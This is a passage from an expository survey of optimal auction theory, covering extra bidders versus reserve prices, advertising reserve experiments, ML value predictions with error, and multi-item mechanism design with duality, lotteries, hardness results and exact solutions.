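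The proof uses the bidders' virtual values, φ_1, …, φ_n. With n bidders, the optimal auction earns the average of the largest of these and zero. With n + 1 bidders and no reserve, the item always goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, so the auction earns the average of the largest of φ_1, …, φ_{n+1}, with φ_{n+1} replacing the zero. A bidder's virtual value averages to their lowest possible value, because that is what the seller would earn by charging the highest price that everyone would accept. If this lowest value is at least zero, the replacement cannot reduce average revenue, because the seller loses nothing on average when the other virtual values are all negative and earns at least as much when one of them is positive.

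The result for independent private values assumes that bidders are risk-neutral and share a regular distribution, and that the extra bidder is "serious", meaning that their value is at least the seller's own. Bulow and Klemperer calculate that, with uniformly distributed values, a second bidder must be serious with probability at least 3/4 for adding them to be worth more to the seller than setting the best price for the first. For a third bidder, the minimum probability is 1/2.

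If bidders differ, the effect of adding one depends on which kind is added. In the earlier example with values uniform on [0,1] and [0,2], the optimal auction earns 0.646. Dropping the reserves and adding another bidder of the weaker kind earns 0.583, but adding one of the stronger kind instead earns 0.792.

For k identical units, the theorem requires k extra bidders. With three units and three bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, the optimal auction earns 0.75. An auction with no reserve earns only 0.60 with four bidders and about 1.29 with six.

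Bulow and Klemperer conclude that sellers will often do better by looking for more bidders than by working out the best mechanism. But they take the number of bidders as given, and bidders may have to spend money before they can bid. *Why Do Sellers (Usually) Prefer Auctions?* (Bulow and Klemperer, 2009) compares a simultaneous auction with a process in which potential buyers decide one after another whether to enter. The sequential process is more efficient, but early buyers can bid high to keep others out, so the simultaneous auction usually earns the seller more. *When Should Sellers Use Auctions?* (Roberts and Sweeting, 2013) shows that a sequential process can be significantly better for both buyers and sellers if buyers with higher values are more likely to enter. It illustrates this with parameters estimated from US Forest Service timber auctions.

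### Reserve prices in advertising auctions

Search engines cannot easily add advertisers, but they have a lot of bid data. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, tested Myerson's reserve prices, though not the whole of his auction, in a large field experiment at Yahoo. They adapted the optimal reserve to auctions that sell several advertising slots at once and, according to Cole and Roughgarden, derived the value distributions from recent bids. Revenue rose substantially after Yahoo introduced the new reserves.

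*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* describes a later experiment at a major publisher that sells advertising space through real-time auctions. Reserve prices raised the publisher's revenue by 35 percent compared with a reserve of zero. The experiment also produced evidence that advertisers need a minimum number of impressions. If so, their bids in one auction depend on what they expect to win in others, which a model of a single auction leaves out.

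### Predictions of individual values

A seller may also have a machine-learning model that predicts what a particular bidder will pay today. *Auction Design using Value Prediction with Hallucinations* (Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki, 2025) derives the optimal auction when such a prediction is sometimes worthless. The seller knows the regular distribution F of each bidder's value and sees a prediction s of that value. The prediction is correct with probability 1 − γ. With probability γ it is a *hallucination*, a draw from F that is independent of the bidder's value. The seller knows γ but cannot tell which predictions are hallucinations.

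For one buyer, the best response to a prediction depends on how high it is. If the buyer's value is uniform on [0,1], a price p at or below s sells with probability 1 − γp, and a price above s sells only if the prediction is a hallucination and the value exceeds p. With γ = 0.75, the best prices are:

| Prediction s | Best price | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.23 | 0.5 | Even a correct prediction would bring in little, so the seller ignores it |
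| About 0.23 to 0.67 | s | The seller follows the prediction |
| Above 0.67 | 0.67 | The seller caps the price in case the prediction is wrong |

This policy earns about 0.279 on average, compared with 0.25 from either ignoring every prediction or always charging the predicted value. The whole benefit in this case therefore comes from knowing when to trust the model. If only one prediction in ten is a hallucination, the best policy earns about 0.467, close to the buyer's average value of 0.5.

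With several bidders, the seller again compares ironed virtual values, recomputed after she sees the predictions. Each prediction puts a point mass at s, so the usual formula, which needs a density, fails there. Lobel and colleagues show that the new distribution always needs ironing, even though F is regular. For the uniform bidder with γ = 0.75 and a prediction of 0.4, the ironed virtual value is 2v − 1.33 below 0.4, about 0.25 from 0.4 to 0.62, and 2v − 1 above that. The prediction therefore raises the virtual value of a 0.4 report from −0.2 to about 0.25.

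The best policy is different for ordinary statistical noise, where the prediction equals the value plus a normally distributed error. The best price is then above low predictions and below high ones, with no range in which the seller charges s. She therefore has to know what kind of errors her model makes, as well as how often it makes them. Lobel and colleagues also assume that she shows bidders the predictions, and they leave open whether she could earn more from several bidders by hiding them. An error in γ, like an error in F, reduces her revenue but leaves the auction truthful.

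Other researchers do not assume an error rate. Lobel and colleagues describe a line of work in which an adversary chooses the bidders' values and the accuracy of the predictions is unknown. The aim is an auction that does well when the predictions are perfect and still guarantees a minimum level of performance when they are as misleading as possible.

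## Why the method fails for several different items

Myerson's method finds the best auction for one item through a short computation from the buyers' value distributions. Nobody has found a comparable method for two different items, even when there is only one buyer and that buyer is *additive*, meaning that they value a set of items at the sum of their values for each item. In this case there is no competition between buyers, and neither item makes the other more or less useful. Yet even in the simplest example, the seller loses revenue by selling each item at its own best price.

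### Two items with uniform values

Suppose the buyer's values x_1 and x_2 are independent and uniform on [0,1]. Each possible buyer is a point in a unit square, and a list of prices divides the square into regions where buyers make the same purchase.

If the seller sells the items separately, the best price for each is 1/2. These prices split the square of possible values into four equal quarters. Buyers in the lower left quarter buy nothing, those in the upper right buy both items, and the rest buy one. Each item earns 1/4 on average, so the total is 1/2.

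If the seller offers the items only as a bundle at a price P of at most 1, the buyers who refuse fill a triangle of area P²/2 in the lower left corner. Her revenue is P·(1 − P²/2), which is highest at P = √(2/3) ≈ 0.816. At that price, the bundle sells with probability 2/3 and earns about 0.544. Bundling helps because a high value for one item often offsets a low value for the other, so the total varies less, relative to its average, than either value does.

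Manelli and Vincent (2006), in *Bundling as an Optimal Selling Mechanism for a Multiple-Good Monopolist*, found the optimum, which combines the two approaches. Each item costs 2/3 on its own, and both together cost (4 − √2)/3 ≈ 0.862, so a buyer who takes one item can add the other for about 0.195. Buyers in a strip along the right edge of the square, with x_1 above 2/3 and x_2 below 0.195, buy only item 1. Buyers in a matching strip along the top edge buy only item 2. Buyers whose values are both below 2/3 and add up to less than 0.862 buy nothing, and all the others buy both items.

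| Menu | Buys nothing | Buys one item | Buys both | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 for each item | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.816 for the bundle only | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.544 |
| 2/3 for one item, 0.862 for both | 0.333 | 0.130 | 0.536 | 0.549 |

These are the same prices as in the earlier example of two identical units. When both items cost the same, a buyer who wants only one picks their favorite, so only the larger and smaller values matter.

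*A Tale of Two Monopolies* (Chen and Gui, 2025) derives the optimum from small price changes. Suppose either item alone costs p and both together cost b, and the seller raises only the price of item 2 alone by a small amount ε. The buyers who buy only item 2 form a strip of width b − p and height 1 − p.

- Buyers who stay in the strip pay ε more, which adds ε·(b − p)·(1 − p).
- Buyers along its lower edge now buy nothing, which loses ε·(b − p)·p.
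- Buyers along its side switch to the bundle and pay b − p more, which adds ε·(1 − p)·(b − p).

The total is ε·(b − p)·(2 − 3p), which is zero at p = 2/3. The same calculation for a rise in all three prices gives 9b² − 24b + 14 = 0, and the solution that fits is b = (4 − √2)/3.

This finds the best three prices, but the seller could also offer lotteries, such as item 1 for certain plus a 30 percent chance of item 2. Proving that no lottery would earn more requires a description of every truthful mechanism.

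### Rochet's characterization

Jean-Charles Rochet published a description of truthful mechanisms for several items in 1987, and *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist* (Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, 2014) starts from it. Let q(x) be the list of probabilities with which a buyer of type x receives each item, s(x) the payment, and u(x) = x·q(x) − s(x) the buyer's utility from reporting truthfully. With two items, x·q(x) means x_1·q_1(x) + x_2·q_2(x). The mechanism is truthful exactly when u is convex and its gradient, the list of its slopes in each direction, equals q(x). Where u has a kink, q(x) must be the gradient of some plane that touches u at x and never rises above it.

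The slopes of u are probabilities, so they lie between 0 and 1. Individual rationality requires u to be nonnegative. The payment is s(x) = x·∇u(x) − u(x), so choosing a mechanism amounts to choosing a convex function u on the square that meets these conditions.

The reason is the same as for one item, where truthful utility is the highest of a family of straight lines. With two items, a buyer of type x who reports y gets u(y) + q(y)·(x − y), which is a flat plane over the square, and truthful utility is the highest of these planes at every point. Conversely, a convex surface never falls below a plane that touches it from below, so no buyer gains by lying. Manelli and Vincent's menu corresponds to the surface

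u(x) = max{0, x_1 − 2/3, x_2 − 2/3, x_1 + x_2 − 0.862},

with one plane for each region of the square.

For a single item, the surface is a curve whose slope is the winning probability X(v). A curve is convex exactly when its slope never falls, which is the monotonicity condition. Integrating the slope gives the utility, and the payment identity follows.

With two items, monotonicity no longer guarantees that some set of payments will make every type report truthfully. Suppose the seller wants to give item 1 with probability (x_1 + x_2)/2 and item 2 with probability x_2. Each probability rises with the buyer's value for that item. The rule also satisfies (q(x) − q(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0 for every pair of types, which is the two-item version of the inequality that established monotonicity. So if there were only two types, the seller could find payments that make both report truthfully.

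But no payments work for all types at once. If a buyer with values (0,0) has zero utility, the utility at (1,1) depends on which value is raised first. Raising x_1 and then x_2 gives 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, while raising x_2 and then x_1 gives 1/2 + 3/4 = 5/4. A buyer with values (1,1) cannot have both utilities, so no convex surface has these slopes.

### Where Myerson's derivation breaks

The first step of the derivation survives. Expected revenue is still the average of what buyers get minus the utility they keep:

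Revenue = E[x·∇u(x) − u(x)].

Myerson then wrote utility as an integral of the allocation over all lower values and changed the order of integration. In the square, utility can be integrated along any path that leads up to x. If the mechanism is truthful, every path gives the same utility, but changing the order of integration gives different virtual values for different paths. If the seller then maximizes the virtual values at each point, the resulting allocation is usually not truthful.

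One natural choice is the straight line from (0,0) to x. For the uniform example, with m the larger of the two values, this gives item i the virtual value

x_i − x_i·(1/m² − 1)/2.

Both virtual values are positive when m is above 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, so the seller would give both items to every such buyer and nothing to anyone else. A buyer with values (0.6, 0) would get both items and could pay at most 0.6. A buyer with values (0.5, 0.5) would get nothing, and would gain at least 0.4 by reporting the first buyer's values. The rule's average virtual value is about 0.577, and every truthful mechanism earns less than that.

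Another choice is to lower only the larger value until it equals the smaller one, and use the fact that utility there is at least zero. The buyer's favorite item then has Myerson's virtual value 2m − 1, and the other item counts at its full value. This gives an upper bound of 0.75 on revenue, which is also valid but far above the true optimum of 0.549.

The path determines which misreports the seller guards against, because each type of buyer on it is tempted to imitate the next type down. With one item, the tempting misreport is always the next lower value. With two items, a buyer with values (0.8, 0.8) could understate either value or both, and the most tempting lie depends on the menu, which the seller is still trying to find.

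### Incentive constraints as a flow

In *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design*, Cai, Devanur and Weinberg (2018) let the seller mix all possible paths. They assume finitely many types and give each incentive constraint a nonnegative multiplier λ(t, t′), the weight on stopping type t from reporting t′. A constraint's slack is what the buyer would lose by telling that lie. They multiply each constraint's slack by its multiplier and add the results to the revenue. In a truthful mechanism no slack is negative, so the sum is at least the revenue.

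The payments drop out of this sum if the multipliers form a balanced flow. Each type t receives an inflow equal to its probability f(t), plus whatever other types send it, and passes all of it on to other types or to an exit that represents staying out. If the flow is out of balance at some type, that type's payment remains in the sum, which can then be arbitrarily large and gives no ceiling. If it is balanced, the sum is the average of the allocation times the virtual values

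Φ(t) = t − (1/f(t))·Σ λ(t′, t)·(t′ − t),

where the sum runs over the types t′ that send flow to t. Φ(t) has one entry per item. For a single buyer, the ceiling is the average total of the positive entries. Every balanced flow gives a valid ceiling, and the lowest of these ceilings equals the optimal revenue.

For one item, the right flow is known in advance. Each value passes everything it receives to the next lower value, so the flow into v is 1 − F(v), and the formula becomes the discrete virtual value from before. Ironing adds a loop between neighboring values. In the earlier example with values 2, 3 and 6, sending an extra 0.4 from 3 to 2 and back lowers the virtual value of 2 from 1.57 to 1 and raises that of 3 from −3 to 1.

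*Maximal revenue with multiple goods* (Hart and Reny, 2015) gives an example with three types where the right flow is not obvious. The buyer's values are (1,0), (0,2) or (3,3), each with probability 1/3. Type (3,3) could gain by imitating either of the other two, neither of which is higher than the other. One possible flow goes from (3,3) to these two types in some proportion, and from them to the exit.

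| Flow from (3,3) | Virtual values of (1,0) | Virtual values of (0,2) | Ceiling on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to (0,2) | (1, 0) | (−3, 1) | 8/3 |
| Half to each | (0, −1.5) | (−1.5, 1.5) | 5/2 |
| All to (1,0) | (−1, −3) | (0, 2) | 8/3 |

The virtual values of (3,3) are 3 and 3 in every row because no other type sends it any flow. The even split gives the lowest ceiling, and Hart and Reny's optimal menu reaches it:

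- a half chance of item 1 for 0.50;
- item 2 for 2;
- both items for 5.

The three types choose these options in that order, so the revenue is (0.5 + 2 + 5)/3 = 5/2. Type (3,3) gains exactly 1 from any of the three options, so both of its incentive constraints bind, as the split flow requires. The seller relies on this indifferent buyer to choose the most expensive option, which she can ensure by discounting every price by the same tiny percentage.

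For continuous values, Daskalakis and colleagues recast the search for a ceiling as a problem of moving mass as cheaply as possible. In the uniform example, set u(0,0) = 0 and integrate the revenue formula by parts:

Revenue = ∫_0^1 u(1, x_2) dx_2 + ∫_0^1 u(x_1, 1) dx_1 − 3·∫_0^1 ∫_0^1 u(x_1, x_2) dx_1 dx_2.

Utility on the right and top edges of the square adds to revenue, with a total weight of 2, and utility inside the square reduces it, with a total weight of 3. Since no slope of u exceeds 1, utility at an edge point exceeds utility at an inside point by at most the horizontal plus the vertical distance between them. So if all the edge weight is paired with an equal amount of inside weight, revenue is at most the total distance between the paired weights. The remaining inside weight cannot raise revenue, because utility is never negative.

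Daskalakis and colleagues find a pairing that proves Manelli and Vincent's menu optimal. They leave weight unpaired in the region where the buyer buys nothing, which has area 1/3 and weight exactly 1. In the strip where the buyer buys only item 1, they move weight straight left from the edge, and in the other strip they move it straight down. In the region where the buyer buys both items, they move weight only left and down. Utility falls by exactly the distance traveled along every move, and it is zero wherever weight is unpaired, so the ceiling equals the menu's revenue. The two strips together contribute about 0.065 and the region where the buyer buys both contributes 0.484, for a total of 0.549.

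Under mild conditions on the density, every optimal mechanism for one additive buyer has a certificate of this general kind. In some cases the weight must first be spread out around its average position, which is the counterpart of Myerson's ironing.

### Optimal lotteries and infinite menus

In Hart and Reny's example, the best menu without lotteries earns 7/3. They explain why the lottery earns more by replacing it with each of its two outcomes. If the seller offers item 1 for certain at a price of 1, she earns 0.50 more from type (1,0), but has to cut the bundle price from 5 to 4 to keep (3,3) from switching to item 1 alone. If she drops the lottery, she loses 0.50 from (1,0) and still can't raise the bundle price, because (3,3) would then buy item 2 alone.

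With only one item, one of the two replacements always does at least as well as the lottery. Each type then has only one tempting alternative, and removing it lets the seller charge higher types more.

Lotteries can also be necessary when the values are independent. *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design* (Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, 2012) gives an example with one item worth 1 or 2 and another worth 1 or 3, where all four combinations are equally likely. The optimal menu offers both items for 4, or the first item with a 50% chance of the second for 2.5. It earns 2.625 on average, while the best menu without lotteries earns 2.5.

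Some optimal menus contain infinitely many options. The boundary between buyers who purchase something and those who don't shows why. If an option includes item 2 for certain and item 1 with probability q, the buyers who are just willing to take it lie on a straight line that falls by q for each unit of x_1. Each option therefore contributes one straight piece of the boundary.

For uniform values, the best boundary for the buyers of item 2 alone is flat at x_2 = 2/3. If the density of each value is instead proportional to e^(−v²/2) on [0,1], the right-hand side of a bell curve, then Chen and Gui's condition, applied at each x_1 separately, gives a boundary that starts at about 0.636 and curves downward. To follow this curve, the seller must offer a continuum of options, each combining item 2 with a chance of getting item 1. These chances cover every value from zero to nearly 4 percent, and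 the next option on the menu is the full bundle.

The gain from such menus depends on whether the buyer's values for the items are independent. *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (Giannakopoulos and Hahn, 2026) proves that for one additive buyer with independent values, the optimal revenue is at most 2.5 times the revenue from the better of selling the items separately and selling them as a single bundle. For two items with the same distribution, selling separately comes within a factor of about 1.28 of the optimum. When the values are correlated, the best menu without lotteries can earn an arbitrarily small share of the optimum.

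### Revenue that falls when values rise

A seller of one item never loses when the buyer's value goes up, because in any truthful mechanism a buyer with a higher value pays at least as much. With two items, a buyer who values each item more can pay less. Suppose item 1 costs 1, item 2 costs 2, and the two together cost 4. A buyer with values (1, 2.3) buys item 2 and pays 2. A buyer with values (2, 2.7) would gain 0.7 from item 2 but 1 from item 1, so this buyer buys item 1 and pays only 1.

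Hart and Reny show that revenue can fall when buyers' values rise, even if the seller changes her prices in response. In their example, half of all buyers have values (2,3), a quarter have values (1,1), a share α have values (2,2), and the rest have values (1,2). Raising α increases some buyers' value for item 1 from 1 to 2. For any α up to 1/12, the optimal menu charges 1 for item 1, 2 for item 2 and 4 for both, and it earns 11/4 − α. As α rises from 0 to 1/12, revenue falls from 2.75 to about 2.67 because the buyers whose values have risen switch from item 2 to the cheaper item 1.

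Optimal revenue can also fall as values rise when the items' values are independent draws from a common distribution, though the drop in Hart and Reny's example is much smaller. Each item is worth 10, 46, 47, 80 or 100, and moving a probability of 1/9,000 from 10 to 13 lowers the optimal revenue from 69.47145 to 69.47126. Hart and Reny also prove that revenue cannot fall if the original optimal menu has no lotteries and its prices depend only on the number of items, as in the uniform example.

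*Simple Mechanisms for a Subadditive Buyer and Applications to Revenue Monotonicity* (2015) uses the performance of simple menus to limit how far optimal revenue can drop when the buyer's values rise. Selling the items separately and selling them as a single bundle both earn more as values rise. If the better of the two always earns at least a certain share of the optimum, higher values can never push the optimum below that share of its old level. For independent values, the paper showed that the optimum can drop by a factor of at most 6, which Giannakopoulos and Hahn's result reduces to 2.5. The drop has no limit when values are correlated.

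A seller might want to avoid menus under which buyers with higher values pay less. Ben Moshe, Hart and Nisan (2022), in *Monotonic Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods*, show that under this restriction, a seller with k items earns at most k times what she would earn by selling the items separately. For some correlated values, that is a negligible fraction of the optimal revenue.

### What the hardness results cover

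If the buyer has finitely many possible types, a linear program can find the optimal mechanism, including any lotteries. The program's size depends on the number of types, which grows quickly with the number of items. If each of 30 items has two possible values, the buyer has about a billion possible types, although the seller needs only 30 short distributions to describe them.

In *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design*, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no algorithm can both find and run an optimal mechanism in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the seller's description of the value distributions. This holds even for a single additive buyer whose values are independent, with two possible values for each item. The theorem allows lotteries and mechanisms of any format, so the difficulty does not come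 from limiting the seller to whole bundles.

Finding the optimal auction for several different items is *#P-hard*, so an efficient algorithm for it could also count the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. *On the Complexity of Simple and Optimal Deterministic Mechanisms* (Chen, Matikas and colleagues, 2017) proves the same hardness for menus without lotteries, and *Optimal Pricing is Hard* (2015) shows that even pricing a single bundle can be difficult.

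| Task for one additive buyer | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find and run the best mechanism | Independent, two possible values per item | Hard |
| Find the best menu without lotteries | Independent, two possible values per item | Hard, even if the best menu is known to have only item prices and one bundle price |
| Decide whether separate sale, or a single bundle, is the best menu without lotteries | Independent, two possible values per item | Hard |
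| Find the best price for the bundle | Independent | Hard, even with only two candidates |
| Find the best mechanism | Same two-valued distribution for every item | Efficient |
| Find the best menu without lotteries | Independent, fixed number of items | Efficient |
| Find the best mechanism | Every type listed with its probability | Efficient in the length of the list |

The theorems are about finding exact optima as the number of items grows, and they don't rule out good approximations. To price a bundle exactly, the seller has to know the probability that the sum of many values reaches the price, which can require counting an enormous number of combinations. She can estimate this probability closely by simulation, but the estimate may not be accurate enough to show which of two nearly equal prices is better.

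Two items with continuous values are difficult because there is no general formula for the optimal mechanism, a difficulty that the hardness results also do not explain. If a seller rounds each value to one of 100 levels, the problem becomes a large but finite linear program with 10,000 types and about 100 million incentive constraints. The solution is a table of allocations and payments, and she would still have to guess the exact menu from it.

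### Several items or several bidders

These problems come from adding items, not bidders. Myerson's method handles one item and any number of bidders, however much they differ. With several items, the lotteries, infinite menus, falling revenue and computational hardness all appear even with a single buyer.

In the framework of Cai and colleagues, each bidder has a separate flow between their own types, so bidders with different distributions have different flows. Each item goes to the bidder with the highest positive virtual value for it. The seller still has to find flows for which this allocation is truthful, and a bidder's chance of winning depends on the rivals.

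Mertzanidis and Terzoglou (2024), in *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms*, worked out the optimal flows for several bidders and two items, each worth either a low or a high amount to each bidder. If both items have the same distribution, one kind of flow is optimal for every bidder, whatever the number of bidders and even if some are more likely than others to have high values. If the items have different distributions and the bidders are identical, the optimal flow takes one of seven forms, depending on the probabilities and the number of bidders. In this setting, differences between items complicate the solution more than differences between bidders do.

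Having several bidders creates one new difficulty when there are also several items. With a single buyer, DSIC and BIC are the same condition because there are no rivals, and with a single item, the best DSIC and BIC auctions earn equal revenue. Cai and colleagues note that with several bidders and several items, the optimal BIC auction may not be DSIC. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) explain in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* that a seller who insists on DSIC needs a balanced flow for each bidder and each possible list of the rivals' reports. They then train a neural network to choose the flows. If three bidders each have ten possible values for each of three items, the linear program for the auction itself has to cover a billion combinations of reports.

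## The multi-item auctions that have been solved exactly

Researchers have no general method for finding the optimal auction for several different items, so they have solved individual settings exactly, one at a time. In most of the proofs, they guess an optimal auction and a dual bound, which is a proven upper limit on the revenue of any truthful auction, and then check that the auction's revenue equals the bound.

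### One additive buyer

Yiannis Giannakopoulos and Elias Koutsoupias solved the case of up to six items whose values are independent and uniform on [0,1]. According to Mertzanidis and Terzoglou, exact solutions had not gone beyond three items since Manelli and Vincent's work. The solution, called the *Straight-Jacket Auction*, uses no lotteries, and its price depends only on how many items the buyer takes. With m items for sale, the seller sets the price of one item, then of two, and so on, choosing the price of r items so that a buyer who cared about only r of the items would buy nothing with probability 1 − r/(m + 1).

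For two items, this rule gives Manelli and Vincent's prices of 2/3 and 0.862. For three items, the probabilities of buying nothing are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives prices of 0.75 for one item, about 1.146 for two and about 1.226 for all three. This menu earns about 0.875 on average, compared with 0.861 from the best single bundle and 0.75 from selling the items separately. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias conjectured that the rule is optimal for any number of items, but proved it only for up to six.

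When the items differ, the optimal menu may need a lottery. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos solved an example in which item 1's value is uniform on [4,16] and item 2's is uniform on [4,7]. Under the optimal menu, a buyer can pay 12 for both items, or 8 for item 2 and a 50 percent chance of item 1. Every buyer who values item 1 at 8 or more takes both. The rest take the lottery if half their value for item 1 plus their value for item 2 is at least 8.

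| Menu | Average revenue |
|---|---|
| Item 1 for 8, item 2 for 4 | 9.33 |
| Both items only, for 10.91 | 9.63 |
| Item 2 for 5.50, both for 11.94 | 9.70 |
| Item 2 with half a chance of item 1 for 8, both for 12 | 9.78 |

The proof uses the weights from the previous section, which measure how much a buyer's utility at each point of the value range adds to or subtracts from revenue. For each value of item 1 between 4 and 8, the proof adds up the weights of the buyers who take the lottery. The total is negative at both ends of this range and positive in the middle. If the seller let the chance of getting item 1 rise gradually with its value, instead of holding it at one half, utility would rise at the ends relative to the middle, and revenue would fall.

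If the buyer's lowest possible values are high enough, the best menu is a single bundle at a price that every buyer accepts. Mertzanidis and Terzoglou prove this for any number of items with independent values, each drawn from a finite list that may differ from item to item. Their proof uses a flow in which every type sends all its probability directly to the type with the lowest values. Suppose two items are each worth a or a + 1 with equal probability. Their condition guarantees that the bundle is optimal when a exceeds 4, although it is already optimal when a exceeds 1.5.

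### One buyer who wants a single item

A *unit-demand* buyer wants at most one of the items. Gregory Pavlov solved the case of two items with independent values uniform on [c, c + 1] in 2011, for both unit-demand and additive buyers. If the values are uniform on [0,1], the seller charges a unit-demand buyer 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 for either item. If they are uniform on [2,3], she earns more by also offering a coin toss that decides which item the buyer gets. Buyers who are nearly indifferent between the items pay about 2.115 for the toss, while those with a strong preference pay about 2.282 to choose. This menu earns about 2.133, compared with 2.113 from the best single price.

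Hashimoto, Kuwahara and Nonaka (2025), in *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design*, extended this to any number of items. They trained a neural network on problems with two or three items, guessed the general rule from its output, and proved it by duality.

One of their theorems covers independent values on [0,1] where the probability that item j is worth x or less is x^(α_j), for any positive α_j. The numbers α_j may differ between items, and α_j = 1 is the uniform distribution. The best menu nevertheless charges the same price for every item:

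(A + 1)^(−1/A), where A is the sum of the α_j.

This is the price the seller would charge for a single item worth the highest of the buyer's values, because the probability that all the values are at most x is x^A. With α_1 = 1 and α_2 = 2, both items have a price of about 0.630, even though item 2 tends to be worth more, and the revenue is about 0.472. Dropping the requirement that utility be convex can only raise the maximum revenue, and the proof shows that this price still achieves the maximum without it.

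Their other theorem covers a unit-demand buyer and any number of items with independent values uniform on [c, c + 1]. A single price for the buyer's choice of item is optimal if and only if c is at most a threshold that depends on the number of items. Solving their equation gives a threshold of exactly 1 for two items and about 1.31 for three. For an additive buyer, by contrast, selling all the items as a single bundle becomes optimal when c is large. The additive buyer benefits from every item in the bundle, while the unit-demand buyer uses only one, so when values are high the seller can earn more by charging the unit-demand buyer extra to choose the item.

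### Several bidders: the two-level case

Andrew Yao's *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction* (2016) gave the first explicit solution for several bidders and several items, according to Mertzanidis and Terzoglou. It covers two items and any number of additive bidders. Every bidder's value for every item is drawn independently from the same distribution, which has only two possible values. Yao derived the highest revenue of both DSIC and BIC auctions and proved that the two are equal exactly when selling the items separately is optimal.

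The smallest example has two bidders and two items, and each bidder's value for each item is equally likely to be 1 or 2. If the seller offers the items separately at a price of 2, each item sells with probability 3/4 and she earns an average of 3 in total.

The best DSIC auction still charges 2 for each item, but if one bidder reports 1 for both items, the other may buy the pair for 3. A bidder with values 2 and 1 then pays 3 instead of 2, while a bidder who values both items at 2 pays 3 instead of 4. Revenue rises by 1 in 4 of the 16 equally likely combinations of values and falls by 1 in 2 of them, so expected revenue increases to 3.125.

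The best BIC auction sells more often. An item goes to a bidder who reports 2 for it. If both bidders report 1 for it, it goes to a bidder who reports 2 for the other item, and it stays unsold if neither does. The auction breaks ties at random. Bidders pay 2.625 if they report 2 for both items, 1.875 if they report 2 for only one, and nothing if they report 1 for both, whether or not they win anything. This auction earns 3.1875, exactly 2 percent more than the best DSIC auction.

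The difference comes from what a bidder knows when choosing a lie. A bidder who values both items at 2 could pretend to value one of them at 1. This lie works better if the bidder copies the rival's report whenever the rival reports 2 for just one item, but that requires knowing the rival's report. A BIC auction only has to deter lies chosen without that knowledge, so it can leave this bidder an average gain of 0.375. A DSIC auction with the same allocation would have to leave the bidder at least 0.5. Each of the two bidders values both items at 2 a quarter of the time, so the extra 0.125 costs the seller 0.0625 in total, which accounts for the whole gap.

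If the high value were 4 instead of 2, the seller would never sell an item to a bidder who values it at 1. She would charge 4 for each item, and the DSIC and BIC revenues would be the same. Yao also shows that the gap doesn't depend on values being discrete. It is again 2 percent if values are uniform over two separate intervals, [a, a + 1] and [2a, 2a + 1], for all large a.

### Unlike bidders, unlike items and more than two items

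Mertzanidis and Terzoglou extended the BIC solution in three directions, all with values that are either a or b, where a < b. They guess the flows, then prove that the auction these flows imply is optimal by checking that it is truthful and individually rational.

With any number of identical bidders and identical items, an item that nobody values at b goes to the bidder who values the most other items at b, if that number reaches a minimum. Otherwise the item stays unsold.

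Bidders may instead differ in how likely they are to have low values, if there are only two items and both have the same distribution. If bidder i values each item at a with probability q_i, the bidder's virtual value for a low-valued item is

- a − (b − a)·(1 − q_i)/(2q_i) if the other item is worth b to them;
- a − (b − a)·(1 − q_i²)/(2q_i²) if both items are worth a to them.

Suppose a = 1, b = 2, q_1 = 0.5 and q_2 = 0.6. These virtual values are 0.5 and −0.5 for bidder 1, and about 0.67 and 0.11 for bidder 2. Suppose also that both bidders value an item at 1. Bidder 2 wins it if he values the other item at 2. If he values both items at 1, bidder 1 wins it if she values the other item at 2, and otherwise bidder 2 does. As in Myerson's auction, the weaker bidder has priority when their reports are the same.

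If the two items differ but the bidders are identical, the solution splits into the seven cases mentioned earlier. The flow from a bidder with two high values divides between the two ways of understating one value, and the right division depends on the probabilities and the number of bidders. In the simplest case, the seller charges b for each item and never sells to a bidder with a low value. With low-value probabilities p and q for the two items, this case applies when (1 − p)(1 − q)/(1 − pq) exceeds a/b. In some of the other cases, a virtual value is zero, and the seller must sell the item with a particular probability to keep the auction truthful.

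### The DSIC solution for any number of bidders and items

*Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the revenue-maximizing DSIC auction for any number of bidders n and items m. It assumes additive bidders, ex post individual rationality, and values drawn independently from one two-level distribution. The optimal auction uses no lotteries, and allowing them would not raise revenue.

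The auction ranks bidders by their *exclusive count*, the number of items that only they report as high, and breaks ties by a fixed order. Each item that anyone reports as high goes to the highest-ranked bidder who reported it as high. The items that everybody reports as low go together to the top-ranked bidder, if that bidder's exclusive count reaches a reserve. Bidders pay b for each item they win and reported as high, and a for each item they win and reported as low. The top-ranked bidder gets a discount of b − a for each item by which their exclusive count exceeds the number needed to win the low items.

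To try to win the low items, a bidder can lower a rival's exclusive count by falsely reporting a high value for an item the rival wants. This never brings a net gain, because each such lie reduces the price of the low items by at most b − a, while the bidder loses b − a by paying b for an item worth only a to them.

To calculate the revenue, let c be the number of items that everybody reports as low and r the highest exclusive count. Let R be the number of high values among c + r independent draws. Each low item has the virtual value

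φ(c, r) = a − (b − a)·Pr[R > r]/(c·Pr[R = r]).

This is Myerson's discrete formula applied to a count of high values instead of a single value. If p is the probability of a low value, the optimal revenue is

m·b·(1 − pⁿ) + E[c·max{0, φ(c, r)}],

where the last term counts as zero if c is zero. In the example with two bidders and two items, the first term is 3. The only positive virtual value is φ(1, 1) = 1/2, which occurs with probability 1/4, so the second term adds 0.125. The same formulas show what happens when the seller has a third item:

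| Auction for two bidders, values 1 or 2 | Two items | Three items |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sale | 3 | 4.5 |
| Best DSIC auction | 3.125 | 4.766 |
| Best BIC auction | 3.1875 | 4.844 |

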